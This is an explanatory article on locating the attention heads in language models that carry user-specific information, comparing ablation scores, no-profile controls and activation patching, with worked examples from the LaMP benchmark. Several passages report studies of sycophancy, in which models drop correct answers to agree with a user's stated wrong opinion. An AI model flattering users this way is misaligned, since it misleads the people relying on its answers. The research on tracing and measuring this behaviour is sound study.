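# Locating the attention heads that carry user-specific information in language models, and how many are needed

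## Attention heads, user profiles and what it means for a head to carry user information

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on what is already in the prompt. When the prompt includes material about the user, such as their old product reviews or an opinion they have just stated, the model tends to adapt its output to that person. Researchers call this personalisation, and most have studied it without looking inside the model.

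Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from the computations inside it. In *Preference Heads in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) applied it to personalisation. They proposed that a small set of attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, encode a user's style and interests and push the output towards them, and they named these preference heads. Judging that proposal requires knowing what a head computes and how information about a user gets into the model.

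### Inside a transformer layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to each vector, so at any depth the vector equals the token's original vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final token into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

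A layer has two parts. Its attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and its MLP (feed-forward) block then works on each token separately. If $h_\ell$ is the residual stream entering layer $\ell$, the update is as follows, in the notation of Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, who leave out the normalisation steps:

$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \mathrm{MHA}(h_\ell), \qquad h_{\ell+1} = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}(h'_\ell)$$

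Multi-head attention (MHA) runs several heads in parallel. Each head computes a "query" vector for the current token and a "key" vector for every token up to and including it. It takes the dot product of the query with each key and rescales the results into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one. The head also computes a "value" vector for each of these tokens, averages the values using the weights, and multiplies the result by an output matrix that brings it back to the width of the residual stream. So if a head at the end of the prompt puts most of its weight on one word of an old review, it mostly adds to the stream a transformed copy of what the stream held at that word.

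People who want to explain personalisation start with attention heads because only attention can carry information from the user's profile to the answer. The profile comes earlier in the text than the answer, and MLP blocks process each position separately.

Textbooks usually describe the attention block as stacking the results of all $H$ heads into one long vector and multiplying it by a single matrix $W^O_\ell$. Cutting that matrix into one block per head gives an identical result in a more useful form:

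$$\mathrm{MHA}(h_\ell) = [o_{\ell,1}; \dots; o_{\ell,H}]\,W^O_\ell = \sum_{i=1}^{H} o_{\ell,i}\,W^O_{\ell,i}$$

Here $o_{\ell,i}$ is head $i$'s weighted average of values. Since the block's output is a sum, a researcher can delete or replace one term without changing any other head in that layer. All the methods for scoring heads one by one rely on this.

This additivity holds only within the layer. Later layers read the altered stream and respond to it non-linearly, so the effect of removing two heads need not equal the sum of their separate effects. Elhage and colleagues also saw hints that some heads erase what earlier layers wrote, by reading it and writing its negative. Such a head could affect the output a good deal without contributing any information about the user.

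The number of heads varies by model. Zhang and colleagues used the instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B, while Izawa and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The developers' configuration files for these models list the following counts.

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Heads in all | Key-value heads per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 | 8 |
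| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 | 8 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 | 8 |
| Qwen2-7B | 28 | 28 | 784 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 28 | 784 | 4 |

Ten heads are therefore about 1.0 per cent of the heads in LLaMA-3-8B and 1.3 per cent of those in Qwen2-7B. The last column reflects grouped-query attention, a memory-saving design in which several heads share one set of keys and values (four heads in the Llama and Mistral models, seven in the Qwen ones). Each head still has its own query, attention weights and block of the output matrix, so the sum above holds and "head" keeps its ordinary meaning. But editing the keys or values, rather than a head's output, affects every head in the group.

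### How a user gets into the prompt

A prompt can include information about a user in several forms. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) append ten user attributes to the question, including age, profession, health and preferences. In other runs they add passages retrieved from the user's past conversations, either alone or with the attributes. Research on preference heads mostly uses a sample of what the user has written or chosen before as the profile.

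That kind comes from LaMP (Language Model Personalization), a benchmark that Salemi, Mysore and colleagues (2023) assembled from public data such as film tags, Amazon reviews and tweets. Each item has an input, a reference output that the real user produced, and a profile made of the same user's other inputs and outputs. One of LaMP's seven tasks, writing email subject lines, draws on a restricted corpus, and researchers commonly leave it out. Zhang and colleagues use the other six, as do *Beyond Isolated Behaviors* (2026) and *Less Is Personal* (2026), two papers on building better profiles.

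| Task | Input | Profile | Reference output | Metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation identification | A paper by the user and two candidate references | The user's other papers | The candidate the user cited | Accuracy, F1 |
| Movie tagging | A film description and 15 possible tags | Films the user has tagged | The user's tag | Accuracy, F1 |
| Product rating | The text of a review | Other reviews with their scores | The user's score, 1 to 5 | MAE, RMSE |
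| News headline generation | An article | The journalist's other articles and headlines | The published headline | ROUGE-1, ROUGE-L, METEOR |
| Scholarly title generation | An abstract | The author's other abstracts and titles | The published title | ROUGE-1, ROUGE-L, METEOR |
| Tweet paraphrasing | ChatGPT's paraphrase of a tweet | The user's other tweets | The original tweet | ROUGE-1, ROUGE-L, METEOR |

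Profiles are often too long to use whole. In one version of the headline task, a profile holds an average of 287 of the journalist's other articles. A retrieval program therefore picks a few entries, usually those closest to the new input, and a template joins them and places them before the instruction. Only these entries are available to the heads, so the user information they can carry depends on the retriever.

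*MoF* (2026), a paper on personalising models whose internals are closed, prints a headline prompt that lists four pieces by one journalist, each reduced to a headline and a line of text. In one of the benchmark's two settings, Salemi and colleagues make test items by using each of an author's articles in turn as the input and the rest as the profile, so any of the four could serve as a test item. For example, the profile could contain a report on the opening weekend of *Black Panther*, "The Weather Channel Is Not Holding Back When It Comes To Climate Change", and a list of 24 touching J.K. Rowling quotations. The input would then be a single line, a joke about whether some unnamed food has another taste in the Hamptons. The reference output would be "Rosé Chocolate Exists, And We've Officially Gone Too Far".

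A model could not learn from any user profile that the article is about chocolate. At most, the profile could suggest a long, chatty headline with every word capitalised. Much of what makes a reference output hard to predict is unrelated to the user, but it still affects any score based on reference outputs.

ROUGE-1 measures the words that output and reference share. If the model writes "Chocolate Rosé Exists" and all three words are in the nine-word reference, precision is 3/3, recall is 3/9, and the score is their harmonic mean, 0.5. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that both contain in the same order, gaps allowed. Here that series has two words, so the score is 0.33. METEOR also counts matching word stems and synonyms, and penalises scattered matches. For the tasks with fixed answers, accuracy is the share of correct answers, and F1 combines precision and recall for each class,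 so a model that ignores the rarer tags loses points. MAE (mean absolute error) is the average distance from the user's rating in stars. RMSE (root mean squared error) squares the distances before averaging, which gives large errors more weight.

A headline in the journalist's exact style would score close to zero on ROUGE if its wording differed from the reference headline's. Salemi and colleagues acknowledge that metrics of this kind do not account for the user.

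How much a profile helps depends heavily on the task. Salemi and colleagues tested Flan-T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model from Google, with and without one. The profile raised accuracy on citations from 0.520, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance, to 0.699. ROUGE-1 rose from 0.163 to 0.182 on headlines and from 0.442 to 0.450 on scholarly titles, but fell from 0.453 to 0.448 on tweets. With GPT-3.5, the profile lowered the MAE of product ratings from 0.706 to 0.620 but raised the RMSE from 0.972 to 1.049, so the average error shrank while some errors grew. Flan-T5-XXL gets nearly all of its scholarly-title score without a profile, so a head that improves those titles may well be using the abstract rather than the profile.

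Some of the benefit also comes from having any example in the prompt. In a second experiment, with a small model trained on each task, headline ROUGE-1 was 0.153 with no profile, 0.159 with a random entry drawn from all users' profiles, 0.162 with a random entry from the right user, and 0.173 with that user's most relevant entry. Swapping one user's profile for another's gives a cleaner comparison. *PRIME* (2025), which describes a personalisation system that stores each user's history partly in text and partly in trained weights, reports that this swap lowered every measure of performance on a task built from an online debating forum.

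### What counts as information about a user

User-specific information includes a user's past writing and ratings, their stated opinions, and their preferences about which personal details the model may pass on and to whom. In each case, the prompt contains information specific to the user, and the output does or should differ because of it. When a model agrees with a mistaken user, for example, the user's opinion has changed its answer. Wang and colleagues count this as a drawback of personalisation, and found that profiles and retrieved memories worsened it by an average of 61.7 per cent across 13 models.

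A persona differs from a user profile in that it describes the character the model should play. Izawa and colleagues used system prompts to make their models evil, humorous, passionate and so on, then looked for the heads behind the change. Those prompts contain no facts about the user. The two can still overlap in practice, since a head that sets the tone of a reply might respond to both an assigned character and a user's chatty tweets. Sycophancy, one of their six personas, is a trait of the model but also depends on user information, because the model has to pick up a user's opinion from the prompt to flatter it. Evidence about persona heads is useful for comparison, but it does not show that the same heads handle user profiles.

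### Three meanings of "carry"

The claim that a head carries user information can mean three different things, and papers often switch between them. An example from *Reflective Personalization Optimization* (2025) helps to distinguish them. A user has tagged two films about a driver for hire as "action", and two others, about a surgeon with a pretend wife and a man stranded at an airport, as "comedy". The new film is about a princess who slips away for a night in Rome and meets an American reporter. A model given only the new film's description answers "romance". A second model uses the user's profile to revise that answer to "comedy".

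If a single model makes this choice with the profile in its prompt, one of its heads may carry user information in any of three senses. The user's taste may be readable from the head's output. The head may move information from the tags in the profile into the residual stream where the answer will appear. Or the answer may get worse without the head.

None of these claims guarantees the others. A head's output can reflect the user's taste even if no later layer uses it. A head can move the information and still be dispensable because other heads move it too. The model's output can also depend on a head that holds no information about the user, such as one that tracks the list of permitted tags. Researchers use a different tool to test each claim.

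Probing tests whether user information can be read from a head's activations. The researcher runs the model on many prompts, records one head's activations (128 numbers per token in all five models above), and trains a simple classifier to predict a property of the user from them. If the classifier beats chance on users it was not trained on, the activations contain that information. Probing changes nothing in the model, so it cannot show that the model uses that information.

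Activation patching comes closest to testing whether a head moves user information. The researcher runs the model on the same film description with two profiles, one from a user who would say "comedy" and one from a user who would say "romance". The researcher then saves a head's output from the first run and inserts it at the same point in the second. If "comedy" becomes more probable, the head's output contains something that differs between the two users and affects later layers. The head may not have copied this information from the profile, because an earlier head could already have moved it to that position. Ruling this out requires checking the attention weights or patching at other positions as well.

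Ablation tests whether a model's output depends on a head. The researcher removes the head's term from the sum, by setting it to zero or to its average over many prompts, and measures the damage. The choice matters because a head often adds a roughly constant amount that later layers have come to rely on, and zeroing removes that amount along with anything specific to the prompt. A common measure of damage is the rise in loss, the average negative log-probability per token that the model gives to the reference output. Zhang and colleagues choose their preference heads by this rise, averaged over many users' examples, which they call the Preference Contribution Score. A high score shows that predictions of what users actually wrote depend on the head. It doesn't show that the head encodes the user's preferences, which their definition of a preference head also requires, because a head that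 mainly helped the model read the article or the abstract could earn a high score too.

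## Scoring a head by removing it

The Preference Contribution Score that Zhang and colleagues use to choose preference heads comes from removing one head at a time.

### From user examples to a ranking

The procedure starts with $N$ examples, each with an input $x$, a user profile $u$ and a reference output $y^*$. In the headline task, these are an article, some of the journalist's earlier headlines and the headline the journalist published.

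The model writes nothing at this stage. It receives all three texts together, and at each point in the reference output it assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. With $q_t$ for the probability of token $t$ and $T$ for the number of tokens, the loss is:

$$\mathcal{L}(M, x, u, y^*) = -\frac{\log q_1 + \log q_2 + \dots + \log q_T}{T}$$

Suppose an output has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02. The loss is 2.30. If removing a head lowers only the last two probabilities, to 0.08 and 0.01, the loss rises to 2.61. The last token's probability fell by only one percentage point, but it accounts for three quarters of the rise because it halved, and the change in a logarithm depends on the ratio. Unlikely tokens can therefore have a large influence on the score, and in a headline these may well be names and facts from the article.

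The next step is to mask one head, number $k$ in layer $l$, and compute the loss again on the same examples. The average rise is the head's Preference Contribution Score:

$$\mathrm{PCS}(h_{l,k}) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,u,y^*)}\left[\mathcal{L}(M_{\setminus h_{l,k}}, x, u, y^*) - \mathcal{L}(M, x, u, y^*)\right]$$

Here $M_{\setminus h_{l,k}}$ is the model without that head. A PCS of 0.20 means that removing the head lowers the geometric mean probability of the reference tokens by about 18 per cent.

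Zhang and colleagues say they mask the head's output, but they don't report whether they set it to zero or to an average, or whether the mask applies while the model processes the prompt. Izawa and colleagues, in their work on persona heads, set the output to zero at every prompt and response token.

The scores could depend heavily on where the mask is applied. A head may process the profile itself, for instance by gathering information about a journalist's habits at the end of an old headline for other heads to use later. Masking the head only while the model predicts the reference output would miss that contribution. Zhang and colleagues may mask this way at least some of the time. Their method for strengthening personalisation, Differential Preference Steering, compares the full model with a copy that lacks the preference heads. Their compute estimate assumes that both can share one pass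 over the prompt, which is possible only if the heads stay active during that pass. It is unclear whether the heads also stay active over the prompt in the PCS runs.

After scoring every head, Zhang and colleagues keep the $K$ heads with the highest PCS, choosing a $K$ that is small relative to the total number of heads. They describe no minimum score, so the procedure would return $K$ "preference heads" even from a model that ignored the profile.

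### The cost of removing every head

Because the reference output is known in advance, one forward pass (a single run of the text through the model) scores all its tokens. Each example needs one pass with the model intact and one with each head removed. For $N$ examples, that is $1{,}025N$ passes for LLaMA-3-8B, which has 1,024 heads, and $785N$ for Qwen2-7B, which has 784.

Zhang and colleagues do not report $N$ for this step, but they estimate that LLaMA-3-8B needs about 13 trillion operations to process a 1,024-token prompt and generate 32 tokens. Scoring a reference output of that length should take roughly as many. On a processor that sustained 400 trillion operations per second, 1,000 examples would take about nine hours, and all of the roughly 18,000 headline examples would take about a week. This is practical, since the researcher has to do it only once per model and dataset. A careful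 implementation could save about half the time by reusing results from the layers before the removed head. For example, removing a head in layer 20 leaves layers 1 to 19 unchanged.

If the researcher saves the loss for each example, they can compute scores for particular users or groups without further passes. A user's PCS is the average over that user's rows of the same table.

Other methods need less compute. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) attaches an adjustable gate to each head, ranging from 0 (removed) to 1 (intact), and tunes all the gates together to make the target text more probable. This takes minutes even for models with billions of parameters. But a gate's final value depends on which other heads the tuning has turned down, so it measures something different from PCS, which is the effect of removing one head while every other head is intact.

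### What the per-user maps show

Zhang and colleagues plot PCS for randomly chosen users as heat maps, by layer and head. For each user, a few heads have high scores. These heads are spread unevenly over the layers, and their positions differ from user to user. Zhang and colleagues conclude that localised components, rather than attention in general, drive personalisation.

The maps are consistent with that conclusion, but two other explanations would produce similar pictures.

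One possible explanation is noise. The approximate counts that Zhang and colleagues give for the benchmark imply only 9 to 12 examples per user in each task, and an average over so few examples is unreliable. If no head had any real effect and the scores varied independently by chance, the largest of 1,024 scores would still lie about 3.2 standard errors above zero. A map of such scores would have a few bright cells, in different places for each user. Splitting each user's examples in half and checking whether the same heads stand out in both halves would help determine whether the scores reflect noise, but the paper reports no such test.

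The other explanation is that tasks in general depend on a minority of heads. Nam and colleagues tuned gates for four Llama 3 models on questions about syntax, common sense and mathematics, none of which involve a user. By their threshold, about 26 per cent of heads helped with syntax, 27 per cent with common sense and 53 per cent with mathematics. For syntax and common sense, most of the other heads were irrelevant. When they repeated the syntax runs from ten random starting points, at most 1.5 per cent of the heads in any model helped every time. A sparse map is therefore weak evidence that the high-scoring heads are involved in personalisation.

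### High scores without user information

A more basic problem with PCS is that Zhang and colleagues compute it only with the profile in the prompt. A head that helps the model write fluent English or read the article can therefore score high, even if removing it would do just as much damage without the profile.

We can find out by leaving out the profile and removing the head again. In an invented example, the intact model has a loss of 2.10 with the profile and 2.60 without it.

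| Head removed | Loss with profile | Rise (PCS) | Loss without profile | Rise | User-specific part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.10 | – | 2.60 | – | – |
| A | 2.30 | 0.20 | 2.80 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| B | 2.25 | 0.15 | 2.61 | 0.01 | 0.14 |

Head A has the higher PCS, so it would be chosen first. But removing it has just as large an effect when the model has no user profile, so none of its score is specific to the user. Removing head B has almost no effect without a profile. Subtracting the rise without a profile from the rise with one therefore ranks head B above head A.

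In symbols, with $\varnothing$ for an empty profile, the user-specific part is:

$$S(h) = \big[\mathcal{L}(M_{\setminus h}, x, u, y^*) - \mathcal{L}(M, x, u, y^*)\big] - \big[\mathcal{L}(M_{\setminus h}, x, \varnothing, y^*) - \mathcal{L}(M, x, \varnothing, y^*)\big]$$

averaged over examples. Rearranging the four terms gives an easier way to read it. The profile lowers the intact model's loss by 0.50, from 2.60 to 2.10. Without head A it still lowers the loss by 0.50. Without head B it lowers it by only 0.36. So $S(h)$ is the amount of the profile's benefit that disappears along with the head, and head B accounts for 28 per cent of it.

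Zhang and colleagues report no control of this kind. They do compare their heads with randomly chosen ones, but head A would also outperform a random head, so that comparison doesn't replace the control. We don't know how many of their preference heads resemble A and how many resemble B. The proportion probably varies by task. More of the heads could resemble A on tasks where the model gets most of its score without a profile, as with scholarly titles.

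The control would also reduce the uncertainty about masking. Zeroing a head removes its constant contribution, and much of the damage this causes should appear both with and without the profile, so the subtraction should cancel it.

However, $S(h)$ doesn't separate the effect of a user's own profile from the effect of having any examples, because taking out the profile also removes every example of what a headline should look like. Suppose removing head B raised the loss by 0.12 when the prompt contained another journalist's profile. Then 0.11 of head B's score of 0.14 would come from having any examples to follow, and only 0.03 from having this journalist's. Substituting another user's profile is a stricter control than taking the profile out, and activation patching applies the same idea to single heads.

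A second weakness comes from the logarithm in the loss. Removing a head might lower a token's logit by 0.5 whatever the prompt. If the token has a probability of 0.5 without the profile, its loss then rises by 0.28. If the profile has already raised that probability to 0.9, the loss rises by only 0.06. The head's user-specific part for this token is therefore −0.22, even though its effect on the logit is the same in both cases. Comparing changes in logits alongside changes in loss would reveal such cases.

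### Contrasting predictions with and without the user's history

Researchers who train personalised models already compare runs with and without a profile, though they use the comparison to select tokens rather than heads. Zhao, You and colleagues (2025), in *NextQuill*, start from the observation that a user's text is only partly a product of the user's tastes. Most reviewers of a film will mention its lead actor, for example. They define the causal preference effect on a token as the difference between two probabilities:

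$$p(y_t \mid x, u, y_{<t}) - p(y_t \mid x, \varnothing, y_{<t})$$

This quantity measures the history's causal effect on the model's behaviour, since the researcher controls the prompt and any difference between the two predictions must come from the history. It doesn't directly show whether the user's tastes caused the user to choose a word, so Zhao and colleagues have to estimate that. They use the history as a proxy for the user's characteristics, and a model that has seen the training data as a proxy for the user. If the difference exceeds 0.05, they treat the token as preference-driven and give it more weight in training.

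Replacing the chosen tokens with the same number of random ones lowered ROUGE-1 on book reviews from 0.231 to 0.181, with similar drops on films and CDs. The contrast therefore finds tokens that are worth training on. This is good evidence that it picks up something about the user, but it doesn't establish that each token expresses a preference.

The choice of model for the contrast also matters. The final score on book reviews was 0.191 when an untuned 3-billion-parameter model picked the tokens, 0.228 when a model fine-tuned on user histories picked them, and 0.255 with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that Zhao and colleagues had trained by their own method. An off-the-shelf model may therefore miss tokens that depend on the user, which is a concern for head studies because they mostly use off-the-shelf models.

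Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Personalization in Large Language Models at the Token Level*, make the same comparison with log-probabilities:

$$\mathrm{PIR}(y_t) = \log p(y_t \mid x, u, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

They call this the Personal Influence Ratio. To test it, they had GPT-4o write a question and a short answer for each of 100 invented personas. For a persona who likes to sew, for example, the question is about free afternoons and the answer mentions stitching clothes. GPT-4o marked the words that depended on the persona and human annotators checked them, which gave about 200 personal tokens out of 800. Classifying a token as personal when its ratio exceeded 1 gave better precision and recall than asking the same model to name the personal words. It also did better than looking for words shared by the persona and the answer. That method found only 26.5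 per cent of the personal tokens, since it misses words like "stitch" that don't appear in the persona.

The two measures can give opposite results. If the profile raises a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.02, the difference of 0.019 is below the *NextQuill* threshold, but the log ratio of 3.0 is well above its own threshold. A rise from 0.60 to 0.70 passes the difference test but fails the log-ratio test.

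For scoring heads, the log version is the more convenient because it uses the same units as PCS. Averaged over the tokens of a reference output, the Personal Influence Ratio equals the reduction in loss that the profile brings, which was 0.50 in the example above. The user-specific part $S(h)$ is then the fall in that average when the researcher removes head $h$. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Zhang, Lu and colleagues apply their contrast to heads, but combining the two would take little new machinery:

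1. Run the intact model on each example with and without the profile, and record the log-probability of every reference token.
2. Remove one head and repeat both runs.
3. Compute $S(h)$ for each token, then average it over all tokens or over the preference-driven ones alone.
4. Rank the heads by this average instead of by PCS.

Restricting step 3 to preference-driven tokens would keep the article's subject from dominating the score. Applying the same restriction to ordinary PCS, without the no-profile runs, would not be enough, because a head needed for fluent text would also help with those tokens.

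Selecting the tokens for which the profile helps the intact model most biases the scores, however. Some of those tokens will be selected by luck, and almost any change to the model will reduce the apparent benefit, so every head will seem to carry a little user information. Choosing the tokens with a different model reduces this bias, and the *NextQuill* result with the 1.5-billion-parameter model suggests that such choices transfer between models.

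The procedure doubles the number of passes, to $2{,}050N$ for LLaMA-3-8B, but the added passes can be short. In the long writing tasks studied by Zhang, Lu and colleagues, prompts averaged 1,364 tokens with the profile and 96 without it. When the profile makes up that much of the prompt and the reference output is brief, as in the headline task, the control passes add perhaps a tenth to the computation.

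Nam and colleagues also fit gates that preserve performance on one kind of prompt while destroying it on another. They used six simple word tasks, such as giving antonyms or capital cities, and presented each either through ten worked examples or through an instruction with a single example. After they tuned the gates on five tasks to disable learning from examples, accuracy on the sixth fell to zero in the worked-example form but in most cases stayed well above zero in the instruction form. Accuracy with instructions sometimes dropped sharply too, as in turning singular nouns into plurals, where it went from 98 to 21 per cent.

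A version for personalisation could preserve the model's performance on prompts without a profile and disrupt it on prompts with one. A model that had lost only its user information would write a generic headline, with a loss near 2.60 in the example above. But the objective that Nam and colleagues use would reward gates for pushing the loss far beyond that, so it could select heads whose removal makes the model produce nonsense whenever a profile is present. Capping the reward once the loss reaches the no-profile level would avoid this.

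### Heads with negative scores

A head has a negative PCS if removing it makes the user's actual text more probable. Top-$K$ selection ignores such heads, and Zhang and colleagues don't discuss them. Some probably have nothing to do with the user, but others could carry a lot of user information and apply it badly. Suppose a user who has tagged most films "action" now tags one "comedy". A head that moves the usual tag from the profile to the answer makes "comedy" less probable, so it gets a negative score on this example even though it is doing what a preference head should do.

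Nam and colleagues put heads with negative effects in a separate category. They tune the gates twice from the same starting point, once with a slight pressure towards 1 and once with a slight pressure towards 0. They call a head facilitating if its gate stays high both times, interfering if it stays low both times, and irrelevant if it follows the pressure. When they removed the interfering heads one after another, the log-probability of the target text rose, as expected.

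The labels were far from stable, however. In the syntax task, between 51 and 59 per cent of heads, depending on the model, counted as interfering in at least one of the ten runs, but no more than 0.2 per cent did so in all ten. Across all three tasks, the highest share that interfered in every run was 1.3 per cent. The same head can help or hinder depending on which others are active. PCS avoids this instability by always leaving the other heads intact, so the sign of a score describes the head's effect only in the complete model and might change once the researcher has removed several others.

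Negative scores can also cancel positive ones in the average. Suppose a head makes headlines more likely to contain a pun. Removing it raises the loss by 0.20 for journalists who like puns and lowers it by 0.20 for those who avoid them. In an even mix, its PCS is zero, so it would not enter the top-$K$ set, although its effect depends entirely on the user. Averaging $S(h)$ over the same mix could also hide it. Scoring users separately would reveal the head, but with about ten examples per user, the researcher would first have to show that the difference between the two groups was larger than the noise.

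## Scoring a head by swapping in another user's activations

Activation patching replaces a head's output with the output it produced when the prompt described a different user. This tests for user-specific information more directly than removing the head does. Removal takes away everything the head contributes, so the researcher must work out how much of the damage involved the user.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists several other names for the technique, including causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation. An early paper to use it, *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), looked for the components that make a model associate a word such as "nurse" with a gender.

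### Copying one head between two users

In the earlier example, the model tags a film about a princess who slips away for a night in Rome as "comedy" with one user's profile and "romance" with another's. To rank the heads, the researcher copies the output of one head at a time from the first user's run into the second user's and records the logits of the two tags.

Let $\Delta$ be the logit of "comedy" minus the logit of "romance". Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, turn the change in $\Delta$ into a score that runs from 0 (the patch did nothing) to 1 (it fully restored the first run's preference):

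$$\bar{\Delta}(h) = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{second}}}{\Delta_{\text{first}} - \Delta_{\text{second}}}$$

If $\Delta$ is 2 for the first user, −2 for the second and −1 after the patch, the head scores 0.25. Averaging each head's score over many pairs of prompts gives a ranking of heads.

The ranking differs from one based on ablation because patching changes only the part of a head's output that varies with the user. If $d$ is that part and $s$ is the part that is the same for both users, zeroing the head removes $s + d_2$ from the second run, while patching replaces $s + d_2$ with $s + d_1$ and so changes the output by only $d_1 - d_2$. A head that reads only the film's description has the same output in both runs, so its patching score is zero, however badly the model would do without it. The Preference Contribution Score (PCS) of Zhang and colleagues would rank the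 same head highly.

Replacing the head's output with its average over many prompts would also remove whatever the head had drawn from this particular film, so it would not isolate the user-specific information. Both runs contain a real profile, so patching also controls for the benefit of having any examples in the prompt.

However, $d$ includes every effect of changing the user. By the last layers, the model has chosen "comedy" in one run and "romance" in the other, so a head that only writes the chosen tag will differ between the runs and get a high score. Patching finds the heads that carry the difference between users, but further tests are needed to distinguish those that bring in information about the user from those that only pass on the result.

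### Direct and indirect effects

One such test separates a head's direct effect on the output from its indirect effect through later layers. Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, measure the direct effect by subtracting the component's old output from the final residual stream and adding the new one, so the change doesn't pass through any later layers. An ordinary patch gives the total effect, and subtracting the direct effect from it gives the indirect effect. A head that writes the tag should have a large direct effect, while a head that supplies the user's taste to later heads should have a large indirect effect and almost no direct one.

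"Direct effect" and "indirect effect" have another meaning in causal mediation analysis, where the change in the prompt is the cause and the head is the mediator. An ordinary patch then measures only an "indirect effect" of the user's information, because that effect passes through the head, even if the head acts on the output directly.

Research on persuasion gives a clear example of heads that affect the answer through other heads. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions preceded by either a neutral sentence or a passage arguing for a wrong answer. They restored one component at a time to its output from the neutral run. In their Llama 3 model, head 24 of layer 17 had by far the strongest effect. This head copies whichever option it attends to, rather than evaluating the argument. Heads in earlier layers attend to keywords in the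 passage and redirect the copying head's attention. A ranking by total effect puts the copying head first, although the earlier heads are the ones that respond to the persuasive text.

### One-word identities

Poonia and Jain applied patching to a one-word change of identity. Their system prompts gave the model one of 16 identities (four racial, four based on colour, four positive and four negative), such as "You are an Asian student" or "You are a good student". Each identity is a single token, so the prompts line up exactly. They tested the model on MMLU, which has about 14,000 four-option questions on 57 subjects.

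They chose ten pairs of prompts, each contrasting two identities, and two of the pairs included the ordinary "helpful assistant". For each pair, they kept the questions that the model answered correctly under the first identity and incorrectly under the second. They then copied activations from the first run into the second and measured how much the correct option's logit rose relative to the average logit of all four options.

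The tests covered whole layers in three models but single heads only in Llama 3.2 1B. In that model, eight heads had a strong positive effect and four had a strong negative one. All twelve are in layers 9 to 13 or layer 15. Five of them consistently attended more to the identity word when it was racial.

Patching whole layers suggested how the information reaches these heads. The largest effects came from attention layers 9 to 11 and MLP layers 1 to 3. In MLP layer 1, patching only the identity word worked nearly as well as patching every token. Early MLP layers had no direct effect on the answer, but when Poonia and Jain replaced these layers' output in an "Asian" run with output from a "good" run, the heads that had favoured racial words attended much less to the identity word. They propose that early MLP layers add meaning to the identity word, which middle attention layers then use.

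The evidence for that route is better than the evidence for the individual heads. The identity word changed very few answers. The ten sets of questions each contained 71 to 300 questions, 0.5 to 2.1 per cent of the total, and nearly as many usually changed in the opposite direction. For example, the model got 164 questions right as an Asian student but wrong as an Indian student, and 149 the other way round. The word may therefore have mainly changed answers that were almost tied. Poonia and Jain also used the same questions to select the heads and to measure their effects.

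The identity here belongs to the character the model plays, so the twelve heads are persona heads. A model might process "the user is a student" in the same way, but this experiment did not test that.

Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, came closer to swapping one person for another. The prompts described members of demographic groups, such as Democrats aged 18 to 29, and Mistral-7B predicted how they would answer survey questions. Robbani patched head 16 of layer 11, whose activations reflected how the groups' opinions differ. Patching this head alone never shifted the predictions significantly towards the other group's real answers. Patching all 32 heads in the layer did so for groups defined by race and ideology, one of the six types of group tested, after correction for multiple tests.

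The reason may be that there was very little effect to find. Replacing the entire identity in the prompt moved the predictions only about 0.004 closer to the new group's answers, while the predictions' average error was 0.37. Changing the whole profile is therefore a useful test to run before patching individual heads. If the answer barely moves, a low score for a head is weak evidence that the head carries no information about the user.

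### Heads that carry the user's opinion

Stated opinions have much larger effects, which makes them easier to trace. Chen and colleagues used science questions from MMLU in two versions, one plain and one in which the user names a wrong option ("I believe the answer is (B)"). They kept only questions that the model answered correctly without the opinion and incorrectly with it. Then they copied each head's output at the last token of the prompt from the plain run into the run with the opinion.

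High-scoring heads appeared in both the middle and the late layers. To tell them apart, Chen and colleagues added a third prompt, with no user opinion, in which the correct option and a wrong one swap letters. If the correct option, "helium", moves from D to B, the model should answer B. A head that also matters in this run helps produce the answer, whatever the reason for it, while a head that matters only when the user has stated an opinion is more likely to carry that opinion.

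In Llama-3.1-8B, the two groups of heads lie at different depths. From layer 17 onwards, a head's scores in the two comparisons were closely correlated (r = 0.85), which suggests that these heads retrieve the answer in either case. In earlier layers the correlation was only 0.26, and a few heads, which Chen and colleagues call opinion heads, scored high only when the prompt contained an opinion.

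The same control would work for user profiles. A researcher could keep the profile fixed and change the film to one that anybody would tag "comedy". Heads that also score highly in that comparison are probably writing the tag, and the researcher could exclude them.

Two further tests help show what the opinion heads contain. The first replaced the option's letter with a description that shared no words with the option, such as "the lightest and most abundant element" for hydrogen. Eight of the ten highest-scoring heads stayed the same, so the heads are not just copying a letter. The second inserted a head's output into the run for an unrelated question. An answer-retrieval head made the first question's wrong answer much more likely, but an opinion head had about a fifth of that effect. Chen and colleagues infer that opinion heads mostly hold a reference to something in their own prompt,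 roughly "the option the user named", which later layers look up.

Swapping activations between users can give a low patching score to a head that carries information about the user. If the head's output means "the tag this user gives most often", it may point to nothing useful, or to the wrong tag, in a run with another user's profile.

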